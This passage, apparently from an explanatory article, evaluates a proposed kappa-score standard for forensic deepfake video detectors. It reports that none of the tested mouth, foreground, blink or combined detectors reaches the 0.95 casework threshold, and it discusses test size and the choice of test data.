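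With equal numbers of real and fake videos, a kappa of 0.4 means 70% accuracy and 0.95 means 97.5%. In a test on 240 videos, a detector could make 72 mistakes at the research threshold of 0.4, but only six at the casework threshold of 0.95. A kappa "well above" 0.95 would allow fewer than six.

On familiar Celeb-DF videos, the mouth detector (0.89) and the foreground detector (0.42) pass the research minimum, while the blink detector (0.38) narrowly fails. With only 240 test videos, the two lower scores each have a margin of error of about 0.12, so the test does not show that the foreground detector is better than the blink detector. On TIMIT-DF, the blink detector scored 0.63, well above the minimum.

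No detector or combination reached 0.95 on any of the nine pairings of training and test data. The closest was the tree trained on joined features, which scored 0.949 on familiar videos from TIMIT-DF. On unfamiliar videos, the mouth detector passed even the research minimum in only one of six pairings, when trained on TIMIT-DF and tested on DFD. By the group's own standard, none of its detectors is ready for casework. Kraetzer and colleagues say they used the detectors only to illustrate the process.

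A minimum score also needs a large enough test. To show with 95% confidence that its kappa exceeds 0.95, a detector could make at most one mistake on 240 videos, half of them real and half fake. The proposal also does not specify which videos to use, although this can matter more than the choice of detector. The joined tree scored only 0.092 when tested on Celeb-DF. For casework, the minimum would have to apply to videos that resemble the disputed one and were not used in training.
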